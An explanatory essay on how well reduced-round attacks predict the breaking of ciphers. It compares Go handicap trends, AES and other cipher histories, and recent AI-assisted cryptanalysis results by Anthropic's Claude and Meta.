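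OpenAI hoped that this would lead to general-purpose robots, but by July 2021 it had given up robotics research. In the comments on The Robot Report's article about the decision, the roboticist Oliver Brock posted videos of a hand doing similar manipulation without learning. Other companies have since made progress on the generality that Marcus found missing. In March 2025 Google DeepMind showed robots running its Gemini Robotics model folding origami and packing snacks into bags. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence had a robot tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data, though it didn't always succeed on the first try. These robots handled many more objects than OpenAI's hand did, but most had two-fingered grippers, which avoided the problem of coordinating five fingers.

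### Go on a board of 81 points

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. Beginners often use a board with 9×9 points, while professionals play on 19×19. The rules are the same on both, but the smaller board has about 10^38 legal positions, compared with about 2 × 10^170 on the larger one.

Programs were weak on both boards until 2006, when Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone introduced Monte Carlo tree search and won the 9×9 event at that year's Computer Olympiad. To judge a move, the program plays many quick, partly random games to the end from the resulting position and counts the wins. It then spends more time on the moves that have done well. The method was attractive because it needs little knowledge of Go, and nobody had managed to write a good formula for judging who was ahead.

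Go programs played very well on the small board. In August 2009, Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, a professional of the top rank, in an even 9×9 game. On the full board, programs still needed a large head start. In August 2008, MoGo beat the professional Kim Myungwan, but only with a handicap of nine stones placed on the board before play. In March 2013, Crazy Stone beat another professional, Yoshio Ishida, with a four-stone handicap.

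The gap existed because a full board usually has several fights at once, each affecting the others. A player has about 250 legal moves on a typical turn, so the search can't look far ahead along most of them, and random games are a poor guide to fights that depend on one exact sequence. A small board often has only one main fight, and the program can search much of it. The small board therefore removed the main difficulty of full-board Go, which was judging a large position without being able to search it.

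Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached that level on the full board by using deep neural networks, one to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. It learned first from games between strong human players and then from self-play. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 without a handicap, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. The full board had taken about six and a half years longer than the small one. AlphaGo still used Monte Carlo tree search, as Berner and colleagues note, so the small-board method became half of the full-board solution, with the networks guiding the search.

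The shrinking handicaps were a better guide than the 9×9 win to when programs would match top professionals, because they measured progress on the full board. Going from nine stones to four took 55 months, or 11 months a stone. At that rate, programs would have needed no handicap by around the end of 2016. This estimate extrapolates from two results, with different programs and opponents, and could easily have been wrong by years. Even so, it was more accurate than expert opinion. In May 2014 Coulom told Wired that beating a top professional without a handicap might take another ten years, and AlphaGo did it in less than two.

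## Attacks on reduced-round ciphers before AI: the norms and the record

Go forecasters could watch the handicap shrink on the full board, but cryptanalysts mostly have to judge a cipher by attacks on reduced-round versions. Human researchers had published such attacks for about forty years before AI systems did. In that time, they developed some habits for interpreting the attacks and saw what eventually happened to several of the ciphers.

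### What a round does

A block cipher such as AES scrambles data in blocks of a fixed size, 128 bits for AES, and anyone with the secret key can unscramble them. A hash function has no key and runs in one direction only. It condenses a message of any length into a short fingerprint, which software uses to check that nobody has altered the message. The usual way to break a hash function is to find a collision, meaning two different messages with the same fingerprint.

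Designers build both from repeated rounds. AES began as a cipher called Rijndael, by Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose it from 15 entries in an open competition. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001), in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*, describe four operations in each round, which act on a grid of 16 bytes:

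1. A fixed table called the S-box replaces each byte with another.
2. The rows of the grid shift sideways by different amounts.
3. The four bytes in each column mix together (the last round omits this operation).
4. The cipher combines the grid with a subkey, a string that it derives from the secret key and changes every round.

A change to one input byte affects four bytes of the grid after one round and all 16 after two. NIST's statistical tests could not distinguish the output of three rounds from random data. But passing these tests is weak evidence of security, because a cryptanalyst who knows the design can easily break five rounds.

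To choose the number of rounds, designers first estimate how many will stop the attacks they know about. According to *New Security Proofs and Complexity Records for Advanced Encryption Standard*, formal proofs for AES had covered only two families of attacks, differential and linear, and confidence in the cipher came from decades of work on reduced rounds. Designers then add rounds to protect against attacks nobody has thought of yet. Kreuter (2014), in *cryptography Digest, Vol 16, Issue 11*, recalls that the designers of Serpent, another finalist in NIST's competition, judged 16 rounds sufficient and specified 32. Daemen and Rijmen, who designed AES, published an attack on six rounds of it and specified ten.

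A cipher slows down roughly in proportion to its number of rounds, so designers have to limit them. Aumasson thinks the number they choose depends largely on how much risk they will accept. Designers don't want their cipher broken the day after they enter it in a competition, so they start with a large number of rounds, and afterwards hardly anyone has a reason to lower it. Keccak, the design behind the SHA-3 hash standard, went from 18 rounds to 24 after researchers, including Aumasson, noticed a pattern that would take about 2^1000 operations to detect.

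### The cost of each extra round

The table lists the attack complexities that Fluri and colleagues give for five, six and seven rounds of AES, and adds two figures from a 2011 paper by Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger. Schneier (2011) reproduces that paper's summary in *New Attack on AES*.

| Rounds of AES-128 | Approximate cost of the attack | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2^16 | |
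| 6 | 2^40 | 2^24, or 17 million times |
| 7 | 2^100 | 2^60, or 1.2 billion billion times |
| 8 | 2^124.9 | about 2^25, or 31 million times |
| 10 (the full cipher) | 2^126.1 | 2^1.2, or 2.3 times |

Analysts often extend an attack by guessing part of another subkey. Each guessed byte multiplies the work by 256, so guessing three more bytes multiplies it by 2^24. The increases are uneven because a method can also stop working after some number of rounds, and its replacement may take far more work.

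The last step looks small only because the amount of computation has almost reached its upper limit of 2^128, the amount needed to try every key. The attack on the full cipher is technically a break of AES-128, though it makes no difference to anyone's security.

### How cryptanalysts read a reduced-round attack

Aumasson describes most published attacks as negative results. The analysts wanted to break the full cipher, couldn't, and published how far they got. He considers such papers valuable because they help explain what makes a design secure, and they mislead only readers who take them as partial victories.

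Removing rounds is one way to weaken the target, and Aumasson lists three others. The first is to give the attacker more power. In a related-key attack, for example, the attacker sees messages encrypted under several secret keys that differ in a known way, which a well-built system never allows. The second is to aim for less than recovering the key. A distinguisher, for example, only detects that a cipher's output isn't perfectly random. Distinguishers exist for 12 rounds of AES, two more than AES-128 has, and nobody seems worried. The third is to simplify the target's internals, for instance by replacing parts of the hash function SHA-1 with simpler arithmetic.

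Figures for the work an attack requires need the same care, because they usually count time and ignore memory. Suppose an attack finds a 128-bit key in 2^100 steps but has to store 2^99 blocks of data, or about 2^103 bytes. Someone who could build that much storage could build processors instead. With 2^28 processors, about 270 million, trying every key would also take 2^100 steps on each, and that many processors are far easier to imagine than 2^103 bytes of storage. The attack is therefore slower in practice than trying every key. NIST's evaluators similarly judged in 2001 that most attacks on reduced-round versions of the finalists were arguably harder to carry out than trying every key.

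To keep these distinctions clear, Aumasson proposes four statuses for a cipher or hash function.

| Status | What the best attack can do | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzed | It exploits the design's structure but is no better than a generic attack such as trying every key | 2^100 time and 2^80 memory against a 128-bit key | None |
| Attacked | It beats generic attacks on paper but remains impossible | 2^220 time against a 256-bit cipher | None |
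| Wounded | Further improvements could make it practical | 2^100 time | Perhaps change the algorithm |
| Broken | Someone could run it now or in the near future | 2^80 time | Change the algorithm |

A 2013 attack on seven rounds of AES was the fastest known until Claude's attack in 2026. It takes 2^99 steps but also needs 2^97 chosen messages and roughly as much memory. On this scale, seven-round AES was only "analyzed".

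The boundary between "attacked" and "wounded" is harder to draw, and large numbers are easy to misjudge. In an early version of his paper, Aumasson describes a hypothetical attack on AES-128 that takes 2^100 steps and no extra memory. Ten billion processor cores, each trying ten billion keys a second, run it until they have a one-in-a-million chance of success. He wrote that this would take more than twelve thousand years, but the figures work out to about twelve thousand seconds, or a little over three hours. (Aumasson fixed a calculation error in a 2021 revision.) Nobody owns ten billion such cores, but the corrected figure makes it easier to see why he puts 2^100 in the danger zone.

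Even when people agree on how much computation an attack takes, they can disagree about what it means. In 2016 the best attack on seven of the 20 rounds of ChaCha, a cipher with 256-bit keys, took 2^238 steps. Aumasson offers three readings: the seven-round version is broken because it falls short of 256-bit security, it is risky because the attack might improve, or it is safe because the best attack is hopelessly impractical. He dismisses the first as irrelevant to real security. The other two are judgments about risk that depend on how fast one expects attacks to improve.

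### The case for larger margins

The best-known advocate of the "risky" reading is the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. In 2000, his and his colleagues' cipher, Twofish, was one of the five finalists in NIST's competition. *Cryptanalytic Progress*, which he wrote with Kelsey, Ferguson and others, argued that NIST should choose a conservative design because the cipher might have to protect data for forty years. The paper cited a saying from the US National Security Agency (NSA): "Attacks always get better; they never get worse." It explained that new ciphers tend to resist old attacks at first, but analysts then come to understand the design and build better tools for attacking it.

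To quantify this concern, *The Twofish Team's Final Comments on AES Selection* (Schneier, Kelsey and colleagues, May 2000) defined a cipher's safety factor as its full number of rounds divided by the largest number anyone had broken. A factor of 1 means the full cipher is broken, and the team wanted at least 2. The table lists their figures beside NIST's verdicts.

| Finalist | Safety factor | NIST's verdict on the margin |
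|---|---|---|
| Serpent | 3.56 | High |
| Twofish | 2.67 | High |
| MARS | 1.90 | High |
| RC6 | 1.18 | Adequate |
| Rijndael, 128-bit key | 1.11 | Adequate |

The figure for Rijndael was unduly low because it compared a nine-round attack with the ten rounds of the 128-bit version. The attack worked only on 256-bit keys, took 2^224 steps and required messages encrypted under 256 related keys. Using NIST's count of at most seven rounds for 128-bit keys, the factor would be 1.43. The team acknowledged the problem and said it didn't have enough data for each key size. It also admitted that the measure favors ciphers that few people have studied, a serious flaw given that the team's own cipher had the second-best score.

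NIST decided not to rely on any single number. Nechvatal and colleagues noted that a cipher with n rounds could be secure even if n−1 rounds were not, but they thought it prudent to estimate a security margin because analysts build on reduced-round attacks. Several people asked NIST to add rounds to Rijndael. NIST declined because commenters disagreed on how many to add, NIST would have to redo the performance tests, and the designers considered ten rounds enough.

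Schneier was still making his case in July 2009, after a team including Adi Shamir had found a related-key attack that broke ten rounds of AES-256 in 2^45 steps. In *Another New AES Attack*, he wrote that if you can break n rounds of a cipher, "you design it with 2n or 3n rounds," and proposed 16 rounds for AES-128, 20 for AES-192 and 28 for AES-256. *Thoughts on AES*, a blog post from the next day, disagreed. Its writer would normally have warned that a small crack can grow into a major break, but did not think the warning justified here and considered leaks from hardware and software a much more realistic danger.

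Aumasson went further and proposed removing rounds, giving AES-128 nine where Schneier wanted 16. Aumasson's ideas have had some influence. The hash function BLAKE3 uses fewer rounds than its predecessors, and projects including LLVM and OpenZFS have adopted it, according to *Too Much Crypto explained*, a summary that GPT 5.5 drafted and Aumasson edited.

Adding rounds doesn't always make a cipher safer. Leichter (2014), in *cryptography Digest, Vol 16, Issue 11*, calls Schneier's rule a weak argument unless one knows what kind of attack the rounds are meant to stop. Repeating ROT-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, doesn't make it safer. Some attacks on real ciphers also work regardless of the number of rounds.

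### Do attacks always get better?

The saying isn't literally true, and the Twofish team supplied two exceptions. Lars Knudsen announced an attack on reduced-round Twofish at one conference in 2000 and retracted it two days later at another. The team also withdrew one of its own attacks after discovering that the attack's assumptions were too generous.

Aumasson concedes that computing gets cheaper and that programmers make existing attacks run faster. He asks whether the attacks themselves improve enough to matter, and looks at the published records. His paper and slides give these times for AES:

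| Rounds | 1998 | 2000 | Fastest by 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2^45 | 2^35 | 2^16 |
| 6 | 2^72 | 2^44 | 2^44 |
| 7 | none | 2^155 (192-bit keys) | 2^99 |

Aumasson concludes that the attacks got better "but not considerably". That is fair for six rounds, where most of the improvement came within two years and another quarter-century has reduced the time only to 2^40 steps. For seven rounds, it depends on whether one counts only time or also messages and memory. The paper compares the 2000 attack with one from 2018 that takes 2^146 steps, and leaves the much faster 2013 attack out of that comparison. The record time for seven rounds fell by a factor of 2^56, but the number of messages required rose from 2^36 to 2^97 and the memory from 2^32 to about 2^100, so he has a good reason to discount the gain. Still, a reader who saw only the paper's comparison would underestimate how much the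 analysts had found.

The largest practical gain was on five rounds, where the attack became about 500 million times faster. This speedup had little effect on the security of the full cipher.

ChaCha is a harder case for Aumasson. Between 2008 and 2019, the work needed to attack seven rounds fell from 2^248 to 2^235, and he expected attacks on modern designs to reach a plateau. In 2025, Flórez-Gutiérrez and Todo brought it down to about 2^148, according to the list that Fluri and colleagues compiled. That is a factor of 2^87 below the 2019 figure, compared with a drop of 2^13 over the previous eleven years. The attack is impossible to run, so on Aumasson's scale seven-round ChaCha is still only "attacked". However, he had proposed cutting ChaCha from 20 rounds to eight, and an attack now exists on seven and a half. In the July 2026 revision of his paper, he takes newer attacks into account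 and still recommends versions up to 150% faster.

SHA-1 is the usual objection to Aumasson's view. Researchers published an attack on the full function in 2005, and others produced a collision in 2017. Aumasson replies that the 2017 attack refined the 2005 one and took about as many steps as had been estimated then, so the mathematics had hardly advanced. In 2019 researchers described a more powerful attack, which lets a forger choose how each of the two messages begins and takes a similar number of steps, around 2^61. This history supports his view of how attacks improve, but it shouldn't reassure anyone who relied on SHA-1. The 2005 estimate was already well under 2^80 steps, so his scale would have rated the function "broken" twelve years before anyone produced a collision.

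Both sides agree that new techniques produce the big jumps, while refinements of old ones bring smaller gains. Kelsey and colleagues wrote after a few years in which researchers had invented boomerang attacks, slide attacks, impossible differentials and several other methods, so they expected more new techniques to follow. Twenty years later, Aumasson saw thousands of papers that were mostly variations on differential and linear attacks, and concluded that the field was mature. They disagree about how many powerful techniques remain undiscovered, and a list of past records can't settle that.

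### The record

The table gives the histories of seven designs. SIKE is a public-key scheme for agreeing on a secret key over an open line, and it has no rounds to remove.

| Design | Full rounds | Attacks on weakened versions | Attacks on the full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 16 | 1985: 6 rounds; 1989: reduced versions, by a new method | 1990: 2^47; 1993: 2^43 |
| RC5, as first proposed | 12 | 1995: 9 rounds | 1995: 2^62; 1996: 2^53 |
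| IDEA | 8.5 | 1993: 2 rounds; 1997: 3.5; 1999: 4.5 | None by 2000, except for rare weak keys |
| SHA-1 | 80 | Early work on reduced versions and on its predecessor SHA-0 | 2005: on paper; 2017: a real collision |
| Skipjack | 32 | By 1999: 31 rounds | None by 2014 |
| AES-128 | 10 | 1998: 6 rounds; 2000: 7 | 2011: 2^126.1, barely faster than trying every key |
| SIKE | No rounds | Not applicable | 2022: about ten minutes on one processor core |

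DES, the US encryption standard from 1977, is the best example of a partial attack that carried over to the full cipher. A 1985 attack on six rounds took 2^52 steps, only 16 times fewer than the 2^56 needed to try every key. Four years later, differential cryptanalysis broke reduced versions, and a year after that it broke all 16 rounds with 2^47 chosen messages, so anyone following DES had about a year's warning. The attack worked even though the designers had strengthened DES against this kind of attack.

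The safety factor would have been a poor guide to which ciphers held up. Before the differential attacks, DES had a factor of 16/6, or 2.67, the same score that the Twofish team considered good in its own cipher. Skipjack, designed by the NSA, had a factor of only 32/31, or 1.03, yet Leichter reported that no one had broken all 32 rounds in more than 15 years.

An attack on a full cipher can also have little practical effect. Kelsey and colleagues counted three attacks on DES that were better than trying every key, but in 2000 they still considered trying every key the only practical method. DES became unsafe mainly because its 56-bit key was too short for modern computers. Aumasson says even DES is "not convincingly broken", while Kelsey and colleagues use the same attacks as a warning. In the more straightforward case of RC5, its designer, Ron Rivest, had thought 12 rounds might be enough,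 but the recommended number soon rose to 16.

In 2000, the Twofish team warned that the worst outcome for AES would be a successful attack within a decade, "even an 'academic attack'", because it would cause havoc. An academic attack appeared in 2011, but it caused no havoc. In the comments under his post, Schneier wrote that nobody should change ciphers because of it and that he saw no danger of a practical attack for a long time. He wanted new systems to use more rounds because changing a cipher is easiest before anyone has deployed it. That argument for caution is reasonable even if AES is nowhere near failure.

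Extrapolating from the number of rounds broken would have produced a much worse forecast. The record for AES went from six rounds in 1998 to seven in 2000, a pace that would have reached ten in 2006. Such extrapolation had worked fairly well for Go handicaps, but with AES the work needed for each extra round rose too steeply, and public attacks that do much better than trying every key stopped at seven.

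SIKE failed in the opposite way. Researchers broke it only weeks after NIST had moved it into the fourth round of its competition for quantum-resistant schemes. The attack recovered a key from the smallest proposed version in about ten minutes, and a later one took 11 seconds on the largest, so larger sizes gave no protection. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, records these breaks, but he counts only attacks that work on the smallest proposed size of each scheme. His totals would omit an attack on a deliberately unbalanced variant of SIKE, in which the two parties' secrets have unequal sizes, so we can't tell from them whether attacks on weakened variants came before the break.

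### Which histories a forecaster can use

Three of the seven designs, DES, RC5 and SHA-1, had partial attacks followed by substantially faster attacks on the full version. People remember these seven because they teach a lesson, so three in seven is not the chance that a reduced-round attack will grow into a full one. Kelsey and colleagues chose DES, IDEA and RC5 to illustrate how attacks improve, and defenders of thin margins like to cite Skipjack.

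Of the seven histories, only those of IDEA and AES have three or more dated results on growing numbers of rounds, the fewest one would want for plotting a trend. Even these two mix different kinds of attack. The 1997 attack on 3.5 rounds of IDEA, for example, worked for only about 1% of keys. Lists of ciphers in current use have the opposite bias. Fluri and colleagues give the best attacks on seven such ciphers, covering from 35% of the rounds (ChaCha) to 94% (Present-80). None of these ciphers has a practical attack on its full version, which is partly why they are on the list.

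The five AES finalists are a fairer sample, because NIST picked them before anyone knew whether they would be broken. By 2000 all five had reduced-round attacks, so having one was almost no help in predicting which cipher would fail. In the 26 years since, nobody has published a practical attack on any of the full ciphers. But five is a small sample, and zero failures in five is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%. The finalists had also survived a harsher selection. Bernstein cites an estimate that about a third of the original AES entries had public breaks within 12 months.

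His own study covers all 69 complete submissions to NIST's quantum-resistant competition in 2017. "Broken" here means easier to break than AES-128, including on paper. By the end of 2023 the count stood as follows:

| Group | Schemes | Broken by 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Still unbroken after the first round | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 (36%) |

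The schemes that NIST chose did worse than the unbroken schemes as a whole, and of the 20 unbroken schemes that it rejected, only two have been broken since. Cryptanalysts may have spent more time on the schemes still in the running, so this record need not mean that NIST chose badly. A scheme can remain unbroken because nobody has studied it, even if it is unsafe. The Twofish team admitted the same bias in its safety factor.

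These are mostly young public-key schemes with unfamiliar mathematics, and Bernstein counts breaks of complete proposals, whether or not partial attacks came first. His rates are a reasonable starting point for a new scheme that has had a year or two of scrutiny. They would greatly exaggerate the danger to AES, which has had more than 25 years of public study and, according to *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, substantial NSA testing that outsiders cannot examine.

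## Claude's attack on seven-round AES

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had improved on the best attack against seven of the ten rounds of AES-128, which dated from 2013. Anthropic researchers Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini checked the attack and wrote the paper on it. The cryptographers who commented agreed that the full cipher was as safe as before, but differed on whether the result deserved much attention and how far later models would get.

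### Several figures for one attack

The 2013 attack has to guess nine bytes of key material. Claude's version uses the algebraic formula behind AES's S-box to avoid guessing one of them, which leaves 256 times fewer combinations to try. Nasr and Carlini explain that a 2010 paper had already removed a different byte from the guessing.

Commentators quoted very different numbers for the cost of the attack, mostly because they were measuring different things.

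| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 2^105 | Messages the attacker must choose and have encrypted under the secret key, before and after Claude's improvement |
| 2^99 | Computation in the 2013 attack, where one step is one AES encryption |
| 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 | Computation in Claude's attack, in the same unit |
| 256 times | Reduction in the number of guesses |
| 200 to 800 times | Reduction in computation |

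The last two figures differ because Claude's method takes more work per guess. At first this extra work cancelled the saving, and Claude needed several more optimizations to get it back. The final attack is between 194 and 832 times faster than the 2013 attack, depending on how one counts operations, and Anthropic rounds this to 200 to 800.

The 2013 attack also has more than one version. Nasr and Carlini started from one that uses 2^105 messages and 2^90 blocks of storage. Aumasson's older figures are for a version that uses 2^97 messages but needs about 256 times as much memory.

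The computation figures leave out most of the work, which is getting the messages encrypted. *An improved attack on 7-round AES*, a walkthrough of the result, calculates that just streaming 2^105 blocks at a terabyte per second would take roughly 20 trillion years. Counting each encryption as one step, the 2013 attack took 2^105 steps to produce the data and 2^99 to process it. Processing took only 1/64 as many steps as producing the data, so making it 800 times faster reduces the total by about 1.5%.

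Cryptographers usually list data and computation separately, partly because the victim's machine does the encrypting, so "200 to 800 times faster" is fair by the field's conventions. But it misleads newspaper readers about how much easier the attack has become.

### A week of searching

An Anthropic researcher built a scaffold, software that lets a model run for days, read papers, test hypotheses with code and pass findings from one agent to the next. The researcher then asked Claude to improve on the best cryptanalysis of AES.

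The first runs found nothing. Claude reported that attacks on even five and six rounds were too hard, and explained that AES is "the most-studied block cipher in existence." The researcher replied that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and need a good amount of prompting. Claude then rewrote its setup so that its agents would look for new ideas, and made some progress on six rounds.

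The researcher next asked Claude why it wasn't trying seven rounds. Over the following days, Claude received only three more substantive messages. One told it to stop searching for simple attacks, another not to switch to a different cipher, and the last asked for "proper research" instead of easy results. Three days later, Claude had the main idea. After a few more days and a total of one billion output tokens (words or pieces of words), it had the attack that Nasr and Carlini published. The work cost roughly $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

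Nasr and Carlini call the discovery completely autonomous, but the walkthrough describes Claude as a tool that the researchers used. It notes that people chose the problem, rejected easier targets and pushed the model until it produced something publishable. The two descriptions are about different parts of the work. None of the researcher's published messages contains a cryptographic idea, so the mathematics was Claude's. But the ambition came from the researcher, and without those messages the project would have ended with a report that AES was too hard.

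The attack on seven-round AES is strong evidence that Claude can improve on expert work in at least one well-studied area, but weaker evidence of how often it can. Anthropic described the AES and HAWK attacks as the strongest it had found after broadening the search to other schemes. Choosing the best results to publish makes a model look more reliable than it is.

The early runs also show that a failure can mean very little. Anyone who had tested Claude on AES and stopped after the first reports would have concluded that it couldn't improve the attack. Aumasson points out that Claude found nothing stronger against AES, but the researcher had directed most of the search at seven rounds and Claude had stopped too early at least once, so its failure to break ten rounds is only slightly reassuring.

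### A month of checking

Claude found the attack in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right. They spent several hundred hours checking the attack and writing the paper, partly because they had to learn the cryptography first.

Besides running the attack on a miniature cipher, Nasr and Carlini tried a shortened version on full-size seven-round AES and recovered all 50 keys they had planted. No computer could finish two of the attack's stages, so they skipped those and supplied the results: the one table entry that should match and the rare pair of messages that a real attacker would have to find. The test shows that the attack recognizes the right key when given this data, but not how long collecting the data would take. To check the speed-up, they also timed the operations that the 2013 attack and Claude's attack each repeat most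 often.

They also wrote a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, that the attack rejects wrong keys with high probability. The proof doesn't cover the whole attack, and the walkthrough describes it more narrowly, as covering the central identity behind the method, with experiments supporting the rest.

The best outside support came from a paper by four cryptographers at universities in China and Singapore, posted to the Cryptology ePrint Archive on July 29, the day after Anthropic's announcement. *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) improves the same 2013 attack. It also uses the same feature of the S-box, whose first step replaces each byte with its inverse in a small number system. The paper reports savings in both time and memory, and new results on three and four rounds.

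The authors could hardly have written all that in a day, so they probably had the idea independently. This makes Claude's attack more likely to be sound, because two groups rarely make the same mistake by different routes. It also suggests that the idea was within reach of human specialists in 2026, though they had overlooked it for years. Bao and colleagues note that researchers had studied the inverse thoroughly but that its usefulness for this type of attack had "surprisingly remained unexamined."

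Anthropic has noted one correction to its announcement, which changed an academic's affiliation and had nothing to do with the attack.

### LEA and Serpent: attacks that run

Anthropic's post also described less famous results that are easier to trust. LEA is a 24-round cipher for small devices and is part of an international standard. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 steps, so nobody could carry it out. Claude's attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages, about a billion, and finds the key in under an hour on a modern desktop. Claude also found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of Serpent-128. Published attacks had needed more than 2^70 pairs and 2^90 decryptions.

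Anthropic said it was much more confident in the LEA attack than in results it could only analyze on paper, even though it had spent less time studying the LEA attack. People checking an attack only on paper can miss an error in the estimated time for each step or in the assumed chance of success, or they can overlook a rare case. A program that has to recover a randomly chosen key would expose most of these errors.

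To illustrate the difference with made-up numbers, suppose that half of the attacks a model proposes are wrong. A program based on a wrong attack would have only a 1 in 2^128 chance of guessing a random 128-bit key, so one success makes it almost certain that the attack is correct. Suppose also that expert reviewers accept 90% of correct paper attacks and 10% of wrong ones. Their approval then has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the chance that an attack is correct from 50% to 90%, so one approved attack in ten would still be wrong.

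Running an attack doesn't show that it can reach more rounds, however. In 2000, the Twofish team already counted nine rounds of Serpent as broken in theory. Claude's attack on six rounds is worth knowing about because it is practical, but the full cipher has 26 more rounds. The LEA result is more impressive, because it covers more than half of the rounds and reduces the data needed by a factor of more than 2^68. In July, Anthropic was still working out how the method extends to 14 rounds and why some keys are harder to recover.

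Claude improved attacks on the stream cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1 by much less, in each case by less than a factor of ten.

### Meta's test of AEGIS-128L

In December 2026, Meta published a similar experiment on AEGIS-128L, a fast cipher that prepares its internal state with ten rounds of scrambling. Meta's researchers used several AI models for weeks. According to EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026), they extended a statistical test from two rounds to four. The new test needs 65,536 encryptions instead of every permitted input. Another test, applied to an internal part of the cipher, covered six rounds. That only matched the previous record for rounds, but it used about four billion encryptions. Two independent reviews reconstructed a proof of the six-round result.

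These tests detect a pattern in the output but don't recover a key. They also assume an attacker can choose an input that real systems don't let anyone choose. Meta found no weakness in the design of the full cipher.

| Target | Rounds | Earlier requirement | Result with AI | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | 2^105 messages, 2^99 steps | 2^105 messages, 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 steps | Key recovery on paper |
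| LEA | 13 of 24 | 2^98 pairs, 2^86 steps | Under 2^30 messages, under an hour | Key recovery in practice |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | Over 2^70 pairs, 2^90 decryptions | Practical, exact cost not given | Key recovery in practice |
| AEGIS-128L | 4 of 10 | Two rounds with every permitted input | Four rounds with 65,536 encryptions | Detecting a pattern |

According to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Meta用AI测试AEGIS-128L加密算法* (2026), Meta's researchers first gave the models the full AEGIS-128L cipher to see whether they would claim a break that didn't exist. After the models had analyzed the weakened version, a different model searched their work for mistakes, which eliminated four claims, and further models repeated the checks in isolation. The first round of checks also rejected a correct result, and it took two more rounds to fix this. Meta concluded that verification was the hard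 part, as Anthropic had in July.

Meta's models got further partly by changing which part of the input they varied. The standard automated tools, in their usual settings, had given the same result whichever part was varied. 凤凰网 reports that this led Meta to ask whether some published security assessments measure the cipher's strength or only the limits of the tools. If they measure the tools' limits, a security margin could shrink when the tools improve, even though the cipher hasn't changed.

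### Real result, small result

Some cryptographers thought the AES attack had received too much attention. In *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Callas (2026) wrote that analysts normally study reduced-round versions of a cipher and that nobody would collect 2^105 messages "in our space-time continuum." He accepted the attack as a real result for AI but said that it wouldn't have been publishable if a human had found it. He compared it to a joke in which a passerby is amazed that a dog can play checkers and the owner replies that the dog always loses. He added that the AIs, like the dog, will get better.

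Callas is right about the practical danger, but he probably underrates the research. Aumasson, who is at least as hard to impress, called the result noteworthy "regardless of the way it was found", because new results on AES are rare. Bao and colleagues evidently thought a similar improvement deserved a paper. Callas also doubted that the new attack was as good as an older one he remembered, which cut the work of breaking the full cipher to about 2^100 steps. He most likely meant a 2009 related-key attack on AES-256, which isn't a fair comparison. The joke doesn't quite fit either, since Claude beat the human record.

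Because nobody can run the attack, Green wasn't sure that the speed-up would remain if someone worked out every detail. The timing tests partly reduce this doubt, but they can't rule out a problem that appears only at full scale.

Green also distinguished symmetric ciphers from public-key schemes, and this distinction is more useful for forecasting than the AES result. Designers of symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share a key, can make the scrambling as messy as they like. Green, in a passage Aumasson quotes, compares this to dragging a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement. Public-key schemes, which let strangers communicate securely without a shared secret, need a mathematical problem with a hidden shortcut for the key's owner. Such problems have a lot of structure, few people have studied them in depth, and Green thought AI could make real progress on them.

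In August, *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) provided evidence for this contrast. It reported that AI agents had found failures in eight published constructions, several of them public-key schemes based on lattices, which are regular grids of points. In each case, the underlying hard problem remained unbroken, and the flaw was in how the designers had used it.

### Are Aumasson's reasons good ones?

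Aumasson goes further than Green and predicts that language models won't break any established scheme. He gives several reasons of varying strength, most of them about symmetric ciphers.

He begins by pointing out that the standard methods for using a cipher to encrypt long messages come with security arguments, so an attacker has to break the cipher itself. This is reasonable for the methods he names, which are old and widely used, but less reassuring for newer designs. In November 2026, the Chinese AI company MiniMax reported that an internal model had forged encrypted messages or recovered keys for several peer-reviewed constructions. Aumasson also asked language models to look for mistakes in the security proofs of papers from a leading 2026 conference, and they found problems in most of them. A scheme with a faulty proof may still be secure, but people have less reason to rely on it.

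His next reason is that symmetric ciphers have no mathematical structure for a model to exploit. The AES attack is a small counterexample, because it depends on the S-box having a simple formula, which the designers chose because it gives provable protection against differential attacks. The structure doesn't extend far, though. According to the walkthrough, bytes lose the relation the attack uses in the step that mixes columns, and the attack still needs the other key guesses.

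Aumasson's main examples, such as the hash function BLAKE3, have no such formula and consist of additions, rotations and XORs (a way of combining bits). But LEA uses the same three operations, and Claude's attack on it was by far the biggest improvement in the announcement. Claude's gain on Poseidon, which Aumasson mentions as an exception because it does have algebraic structure, was less than tenfold. If structure mainly determined where AI succeeds, we would expect the larger gain to be on Poseidon. Two targets aren't enough to refute the theory, especially as Anthropic hasn't said how much effort went into each, but they suggest that the amount of earlier study matters at least as much.

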